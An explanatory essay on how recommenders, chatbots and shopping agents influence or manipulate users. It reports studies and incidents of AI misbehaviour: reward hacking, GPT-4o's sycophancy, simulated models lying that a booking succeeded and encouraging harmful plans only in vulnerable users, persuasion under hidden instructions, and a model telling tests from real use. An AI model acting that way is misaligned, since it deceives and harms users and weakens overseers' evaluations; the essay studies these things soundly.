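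Coercion changes the user's options, as when a website refuses entry to anyone who won't hand over personal data. Deception leaves the options alone but gives the user false beliefs, such as a pop-up's warning of a virus that doesn't exist, so that they choose sensibly from bad information. In trading, the program finds out what the user values and offers it, because both sides gain. For example, a hotel site asks whether a traveller cares more about price or location, lists suitable hotels and gets a booking. Nudging relies on the mental shortcuts people use to choose quickly. A shop might get someone to click on a worse product by showing that their friends liked it.

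Burr and colleagues also describe slower effects, in which the user's beliefs (P) and desires (U) change. A reader may come to think an opinion is common because the feed is full of it, or a viewer may develop a craving for the next clip. A program can cause either change even if it is rewarded only for immediate clicks. In 2018 they found too little research to say whether social media is clinically addictive.

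A program that learns from clicks cannot distinguish trading from nudging. Its log shows that a new layout raised clicks, but not whether the layout helped people find what they wanted or took advantage of them at a weak moment. A service can therefore shift between trading and nudging without anyone deciding that it should.

### What counts as manipulation

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, retells one of their examples, a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or like a "failure". An advertiser who used such information to sell diet pills to a girl when she felt lowest would be manipulating her under this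 definition.

Recommenders fit it less easily, because often nobody intended the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical recommender that steers people into a long video series because viewers feel they have to finish after six episodes. Its designers optimized only for engagement, and the system learned to exploit this tendency on its own. The paper compares definitions of manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and identifies problems with all of them.

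A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. But a system may never act on that incentive, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent would exclude these accidental cases. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending something if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition doesn't require the system to have a mind. One possible test is to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer has its effect, and see whether the system stops. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this kind of intent.

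Judging whether a person was harmed requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise. This means choosing which alternative to compare against and which changes count as bad, and people with different politics will choose differently.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters what they are unaware of, because most people know that an app ranks its videos, but few know what it has inferred about them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if the person doesn't.

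Some of these cases don't seem to be coercion. Someone who knows why autoplay starts the next episode, and resents it, still has every option they had before. Autoplay hasn't coerced them, but it may well keep them watching until two in the morning. Manipulation fits this case better. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that a system can manipulate people who know what it is doing and how it works.

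### The argument

The case against engagement ranking can be put in three premises:

1. The system selects for behaviour that users would not endorse on reflection.
2. It does so by means they cannot see or easily resist.
3. Influence of that kind undermines autonomy.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work supports the third premise. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. He described an addict who gives in against his own second-order desire as a bystander to the forces that move him. If a feed gets people to act on desires they would disown, they govern themselves less. Other philosophers put more weight on a person's real opportunities. They would care that a teenager whose whole class uses one app has no good alternative to it.

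An influence can bypass reflection without reducing autonomy overall, and some nudges make people reflect more. Burr and colleagues imagine one that stops someone from sending an angry email until they have thought about the consequences. They also point out that autonomy and welfare don't always increase together. A well-chosen default can leave people better off without involving them in the decision. Someone who ignores good recommendations to browse the whole catalogue may be freer but worse off.

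There is fairly good evidence that people cannot see the influence. In the search engine experiments, most people showed no sign of noticing that the ranking was slanted, and Reddit users who picked posts near the top said they had chosen them for their content. It is less clear that the influence is hard to resist, since on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Most of the dispute is about whether feeds select for behaviour that people would not endorse.

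### Do people endorse what feeds select?

Burr and colleagues cite data from Moment, an app that tracks screen time, and the campaign group Time Well Spent. Facebook users in the data spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% regretted their use. People who install a screen-time tracker are probably unhappier than most with their habits, so the share of all Facebook users who regret their use may be lower.

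In a 2012 experiment, a program learned what made BBC readers click, using only headlines and short descriptions. The researchers then used it to rank 33 news outlets by their appeal to those readers. The *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* all ranked above the BBC, even though these readers had gone to the BBC. Perhaps people choose news sites and headlines by different standards, and a system trained on their clicks learns only how they choose headlines.

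Psychologists often explain such conflicts by dividing thought into a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slower, reflective "System 2". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) analyses what happens when a platform optimises engagement for users with such inconsistent preferences, and suggests how it could tell whether it is serving System 1 to the detriment of System 2.

A platform cannot tell from watch time alone whether viewers value what they watched. A viewer might spend an hour on one feed with clips they are glad to have seen, and an hour on another with clips that are hard to stop watching and leave them wishing they had gone for a walk. To tell the feeds apart, the platform needs a decision the viewer makes at a calmer moment, such as an answer to a survey or a choice to delete the app.

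A model can show that what users engage with may differ from what they value on reflection, but not how often it does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a direct test on Twitter from February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

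Overall, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which counts against any claim that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. But they rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). The ranking chose political tweets that people said they wanted less, although Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

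The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged each tweet in a survey, whereas on Twitter they might have scrolled past it.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) report a more striking result from a much smaller study. They gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight other posts according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. The study kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin, so it can't show how common this gap is.

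Twenty of these people then arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a curious 18-year-old with no settled politics. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The ideal feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, so the participants must have tended to place high-engagement posts low. They mostly favoured trustworthy sources and a balance of views, and were less concerned with entertainment.

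This shows what young people think a good feed looks like, which may differ from the feed they would want for themselves at the end of a long day. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, whereas a real one would be personalised. Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. Even people with clear values may therefore need help acting on them.

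As Brown recounts, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let participants set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them until the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is better evidence than a survey because people gave up phone time they would otherwise have had. But the experiment measured how long people used their phones, so it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from ranking.

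These studies support a narrower claim than the first premise. Many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, and engagement ranking picks political posts that people say they want less. For other posts, the Twitter study found that people slightly preferred what the ranking picked.

### Objections

Defenders of these services point out that people agree to use them and can leave. That seems a good enough answer for a recipe app. But agreeing to use a feed doesn't mean agreeing to every method it might learn for holding one's attention, and nobody can consent to an influence they don't know about. Leaving can also mean losing touch with friends. Burr and colleagues mention a German competition case about whether Facebook's popularity allowed it to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data. In the screen-time experiment, most participants wanted a restraint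 even though they could have put the phone down at any time, which further weakens the argument that people are free to leave.

Another reply is that advertisers have always played on envy, fear and habit. That is true, but an advertiser can't use a billboard to find out which passers-by are easiest to tempt. Burr and colleagues cite studies of 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to a person's personality got up to 40% more clicks, and up to 50% more purchases, than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These are the largest relative gains, on rates that are usually very low, so the advertisements are far from controlling people's choices. The difference from older advertising seems to be one of degree. But a practice isn't acceptable just because it is old, and some of the older advertising may have been wrong too.

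Recommenders also help people choose. Nobody can compare a billion videos, and someone with ten good options may be better able to do what they want than someone facing the whole catalogue. Burr and colleagues agree that this is the great benefit of trading. But it only justifies having some kind of filter. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study also filtered posts, and their standards put quite different ones at the top.

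The objection that what people say they want may be only an ideal is harder to answer. People may tell researchers they want documentaries because a thoughtful person would, but the videos of funny accidents they pick when tired at midnight reflect what they want just as much. Kim and colleagues' task is especially open to this objection, because it is easy to recommend fact-checks for somebody else. The Twitter study is less open to it, since people judged particular tweets they had just read. People who lock their own phones have also acted on what they say they want.

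The reflective self may not always be right, though. Someone who has planned every evening for self-improvement may do well to listen to the part of them that wants to laugh. What people endorse can also be bad for others. When the Twitter researchers re-ranked tweets by what each user said they wanted, the timelines became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. We can't object to that result on grounds of autonomy, because the ranking followed what users said they wanted.

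### Preferences about preferences

The last objection is that no preferences are free of influence, so there is no original self for a feed to corrupt. Parents, schools, friends and bookshops all shape what people want.

Ashton and Franklin offer an answer based on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise but wish they liked it. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes. People also care how their tastes change, and usually welcome changes that come from their own learning but resent those that somebody else has engineered.

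On this view, what matters is whether the person welcomes the change and the way it came about, not whether the new preference has outside causes, since every preference does. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject some technical remedies for preference shifts, such as penalising a recommender for moving people away from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. That penalty would apply equally to a shift the user had hoped for.

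Some people would rather have the recommender ask users. It could warn them before showing something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn about violence. It could also tell a user that it has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a service next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed, though they add that companies will not always like the answers.

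Ashton and Franklin admit that a system that can change what people want might also change their meta-preferences, or what they want to want. They leave open how easy that would be, though they note that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a serious illness might change both. Meta-preferences therefore give a recommender a steadier target than clicks do, but they don't protect people completely. They are also hard to learn in practice, because many people ignore the controls platforms already provide and few would want to answer questions before every song.

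### Being oneself

Brown makes a related argument about authenticity, that recommenders hinder people from acting on the desires they endorse on reflection but can help them understand themselves. Authenticity depends partly on each.

Recommenders hinder autonomy because they infer preferences from behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people endorse. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have liked it, hated it, or stopped scrolling because someone was talking to them. Brown concludes that recommenders work against people's second-order desires by design, but that goes further than the evidence. Even a poor signal can be better than none, and users in the Twitter study slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall to the newest ones.

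Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House as an example of how recommenders can help. House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. Friends can teach people about themselves in the same way, but a recommender may pick up patterns that friends miss.

This influence may also mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose app fills her feed with posts for conservative Muslim women because of her neighbourhood. Farah thinks the posts mean she must be behaving like a conservative, so she starts avoiding her relatives. Even if seeing less of them turns out well for her, she has done it for a false reason.

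Brown therefore wants recommenders that people can control and that explain their recommendations. "Because people like you watched this" would not be enough for Farah, who needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address. Brown sees a tension between the two reforms, because someone with complete control over her feed might never have found the playlist that made her think. Recommenders could ease the tension with survey questions, for instance by telling users which group's tastes they seem to share and asking if they want more of the same. However, current systems are often too complex for an explanation to be both simple and true.

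### Small effects on many people

Some political philosophers think that all these arguments focus too much on the individual. Any one advertisement or ranking has little chance of changing what a given person does, and the stakes for that person are usually low. Few users can therefore say that a platform has gravely wronged them, although people drawn into conspiracy theories by recommendations may be an exception.

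Weak influence can still have a large effect when one company can reach a whole population. Suppose a message sways one voter in 500. Hardly any of the people who see it have lost control of their choices, but if five million voters see it, it moves 10,000 votes. The main complaint is then about power, because only a few companies can exert this kind of influence and only they can measure how well it works. Even influence that fails can do damage if people come to believe that their opponents' opinions are the product of manipulation and stop arguing with them in good faith.

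Individual consent doesn't solve this problem, because a model trained on the people who share their data can often make good guesses about those who refuse. Asking companies to promote whatever is good for people would concentrate power further.

This version of the argument requires the combined effects to be real, but it doesn't require proof that a feed overrode anybody's judgment. The evidence for those effects is mixed. Facebook's voting reminder raised turnout slightly, while removing political advertisements had no detectable effect. Some of the power may so far be only potential, though people can reasonably object to unaccountable power before anyone has used it.

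### A fitness app and a music feed

Two invented cases show where these accounts agree and where they don't. Nadia wants more sleep, so she tells a fitness app that she means to be in bed by 11:15. The app learns from her tracker when she is most likely to respond, and nags her then. (Burr and colleagues describe a real reminder of this kind.)

In their terms, the app is nudging her, and its timing makes the nudge more effective. It has an incentive to change her behaviour and may well count as intending to do so. But she knows what it is doing and asked for it, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't apply, and the autonomy argument fails at its first premise. She may hate the buzzing at eleven and still be glad of it, as Ashton and Franklin's mushroom-hater might be glad of a persistent cook.

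Now suppose the company optimizes the app for how often she opens it. She opens it most when it tells her that her friends are sleeping better than she is, so it sends her more of these comparisons. She reads them in bed, worries, and sleeps less. She agreed to let the app help her go to bed. That consent doesn't extend to using her anxiety to get her to pick up her phone, even though an observer would still see an app sending a willing user messages about sleep.

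Tom's case is harder. He listens mainly to folk music, and over a year his music app plays him slightly more electronic music each week, until he prefers it. He can see and skip every song, but he can't easily see that together they are changing his taste.

Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, the app manipulated Tom only if somebody intended it to. If it just responded to his skips and replays, it didn't manipulate him, even if he might be dismayed when he looks back. An investigator using Carroll and colleagues' axes would check whether the app gained from the change in his tastes, and whether it would have played the same songs to someone whose tastes could not change. To judge harm, the investigator would also need to know what Tom would have listened to without the app, and it is unclear whether to compare the app with the radio, a friend's records or silence.

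Under Ashton and Franklin's approach, the answer depends on what Tom wanted. If he was bored with folk and hoped to find something new, the app has helped him. If he plays in a folk band and wants to know that tradition deeply, he has lost something he cared about. It would be best to ask him at the start of the year, because by the end he likes electronic music, which could affect his answer. The app could also show him the drift after a few months and offer to reverse it.

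The change in taste doesn't by itself seem to harm his autonomy, since people's tastes change all the time without their planning it. The case against the app is much stronger if the company chose electronic music because those tracks cost it less, and didn't tell him. If the app moved ten million listeners in the same direction, each would have only a small complaint, but folk musicians could lose much of their audience because of a decision that neither they nor the listeners knew about.

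## Since 2023: chatbots that learn from approval and persuade

Tom's music app could play only songs that somebody had already recorded. A chatbot writes its own material, so nobody can list in advance everything it might show. Even a program with a vocabulary of only a thousand words could compose 10⁶⁰ twenty-word messages. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the videos on any platform. A chatbot can also fit each message to the person with no extra work, for example by responding to a divorce the person has just mentioned.

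A recommender can learn from a log of how thousands of people responded to the same video, but a chatbot may write a sentence that has never appeared before. The company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would respond to any piece of text, and then trains the chatbot to write text that the reward model scores highly.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers train the model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is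 correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, as with a feed's ranking formula.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on what users like. The company's chatbot, Meta AI, lets people press on a reply and leave a heart, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team took a million replies from real conversations, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the total, and trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. The team repeated this step for helpfulness and safety, using separate reward models and sets of prompts.

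They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot probably give it more hearts and keep using it.

Meta tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight on hearts, and its helpfulness score was 4% lower. The version with a weight of 0.3 on hearts received 28% more, and its helpfulness score was 16% lower. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

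The chatbot also began saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot wished them well and said goodbye repeatedly. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the model raises its score without doing what they wanted. A chatbot that agrees with people slightly too often is harder to spot than one that keeps saying goodbye, and the reward model for hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

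### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear instead of what was true and helpful. ChatGPT flattered its users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

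The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy went away. The data therefore probably contributed, but people outside the company cannot tell how much.

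According to OpenAI, the update did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. An A/B test of whether people like a model is unlikely to detect sycophancy, since sycophancy is meant to please them. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

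### Finding the vulnerable 2%

The year before, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how much worse this could get. The researchers started with a small open model from Meta that had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models simulated users, who talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

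When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, but they couldn't see the tool themselves, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

Most real people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers also tested a therapy setting in which only a few users did. A model might learn to treat those few differently because doing so gets it more approval. If 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice, the model gets 98 thumbs-up by giving everyone sound advice, 2 by encouraging everyone, and 100 by telling the groups apart and giving each the response it approves of.

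When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model identified them from clues in their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other users appropriate advice. Many of those descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left out such clues and the groups differed in some other way.

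Two safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material in some runs, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to flag. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

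No real people took part, and the researchers decided what the vulnerable users would reward, so the result has the same limits as the earlier simulation of political news readers. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment did not need the long horizons that make it worthwhile to change a user's tastes.

### What later evaluations found

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They used software to rate each conversation for its potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem was potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people had Claude write series of romantic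 messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted messages that had not sounded like them.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on those ratings would therefore tend to reward conversations with that potential. The correlation does not show that people liked the harmful part. The researchers also accept that users may have wanted to hand over the decision and may still endorse having done so.

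Companies now test for some of this before release. In October 2025 OpenAI added a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often discouraging or moralising. Anthropic also found that the model can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. If those effects grow, good scores will be weaker evidence of how a model treats its users.

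### When a model sets out to persuade

In training, Meta and OpenAI rewarded replies that people liked, regardless of what those people ended up believing. Other researchers have tested how well models can change people's minds by instructing the models to do so.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political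 chat.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by more than chance could explain.

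The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

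In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had disappeared by the time people received another £1, about four and a half months later.

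Campaigns usually can't afford a champion debater for each voter, so advertising is the more practical comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

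People in these studies had agreed to a conversation about a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot that argues for a position during ordinary use. They built a full-featured assistant and paid American voters to use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

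The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote for it, the hidden arguments shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% interval for the hidden arguments runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so judging by that question alone, they may have had no effect.

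One reason is that people rarely raised subjects that let the assistant make its case. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more relevant conversations, but 40% still never saw a mention. Being in the group raised the chance of seeing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people the arguments reached, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

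Hiding the arguments is not the only possible explanation for the tenfold difference. The open conversation was also longer and stayed on one subject, and the survey followed it immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old when people were surveyed. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much such a delay can matter. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to speak well of it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and by 0.10 when measured three weeks later. A slanted assistant can evidently have a moderate effect when the conversation is already about the subject it is slanted on.

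The need to hide political influence limits how far a company can push it through an assistant, because users may notice if the assistant keeps changing the subject. Even these restrained instructions made users slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A feed can introduce politics more easily, since it can show political content to people who never asked for it. Seven weeks of X's algorithm moved views on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations, though the two studies asked different questions of different people.

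### Sponsored answers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots, after advertising there had earlier been described as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". They tested how well it might work by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books on display to treat as sponsored.

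| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and the reported figure is the average across participants. The chatbot with neutral descriptions did about as well as the search page, so the chat format itself made little difference. The share of people choosing a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The models praised the sponsored books, but success was most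 closely associated with raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. The models also occasionally made things up.

Warnings and labels helped people identify the sponsored books, but the rate at which they chose those books fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Readers can learn from a label that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot is also talking down the book beside it. Telling the model to hide its intentions lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points, but the model still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did, and few people noticed.

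Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by about 1 point among those who had used search. Most people who had chosen the book still wanted it, which is evidence against the idea that the chatbot had pushed them into choices they would later reject. But the stakes were low, and a reader may be happy with any of many books.

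### What companies have trained for

In the experiments on politics, charity and books, researchers told models what to promote, so the results are not evidence that any company has trained a product to persuade. In the best-documented case of something close to that, a company trained a model to write advertising text.

In November 2023 Meta gave advertisers a tool that rewrites their text. The first version imitated sample advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a successor, AdLlama, trained on clicks. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and targeting, which gave Meta pairs that differed only in wording. A reward model learned to give each text a score r so that

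P(text A gets the higher click rate) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Meta then trained the language model to maximise

r − β × (distance from the original model) − α × length

The second term keeps the model from raising its score with strange language, and the third keeps it from writing longer and longer advertisements.

In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, those who had access to AdLlama got a click rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those with an imitation model, an increase of about 6.7%. The difference was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. Advertisers still chose which texts to run, and they created 18.5% more variations with AdLlama. Clicks stood in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The training pairs compare different wordings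 of the same advertisement, so AdLlama learns which wording changes behaviour and favours text that influences people.

Jiang and colleagues say that their model focuses mainly on performance. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, suggest that this focus could make models less truthful. They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. These figures may not carry over to real users on Facebook.

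Meta's chatbot and GPT-4o learned from approval, which can reward flattery but doesn't teach a model to promote a particular opinion. There seems to be no public evidence that a company has trained a general chatbot to move its users towards a particular view. But a chatbot can still push one once it is in use. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

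Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This method should work for an instruction that applies to all users. But it would probably miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which gave bad advice only to users it had identified as vulnerable, unless the auditors posed as vulnerable users.

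## Since 2025: agents that choose and buy for the user

An agent is a language model that can also operate websites and other software, so it can pick a book and pay for it. With a chatbot, even one that disparages the book beside the sponsored one, the reader still picks the book.

Small differences in ranking matter more when an agent makes the choice. The Reddit users who favoured the top posts still chose many lower ones, because their tastes differed. If an agent always buys the item with the highest score, that item gets every sale, even when its lead is small.

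### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Priya asks an agent for "a good desk lamp, not too expensive". The details below are invented, but any shopping agent has to make a choice at each step.

| Step | What the agent settles | What Priya sees |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | "Not too expensive" means under $40, and brightness matters more than looks | Any questions it asks her |
| Search | Which two shops to visit, what to type, how many pages to read | Usually nothing |
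| Compare | A high rating counts for more than a low price | Perhaps a sentence of explanation |
| Choose | One lamp out of 48 | The lamp |
| Pay | Nothing, until she approves | The lamp, the total and the card |

The questions an agent asks can also steer Priya. If it asks about colour but never about budget, it will produce a different shortlist, even though she gives every answer herself. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility, but only with synthetic shoppers.

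ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment system, lets an agent pay with the user's card. As Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026), the user stores the card in advance. When the agent is ready to buy, it shows the user the items, the price and the card it will use, and the user approves with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token that stands in for the card, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real number.

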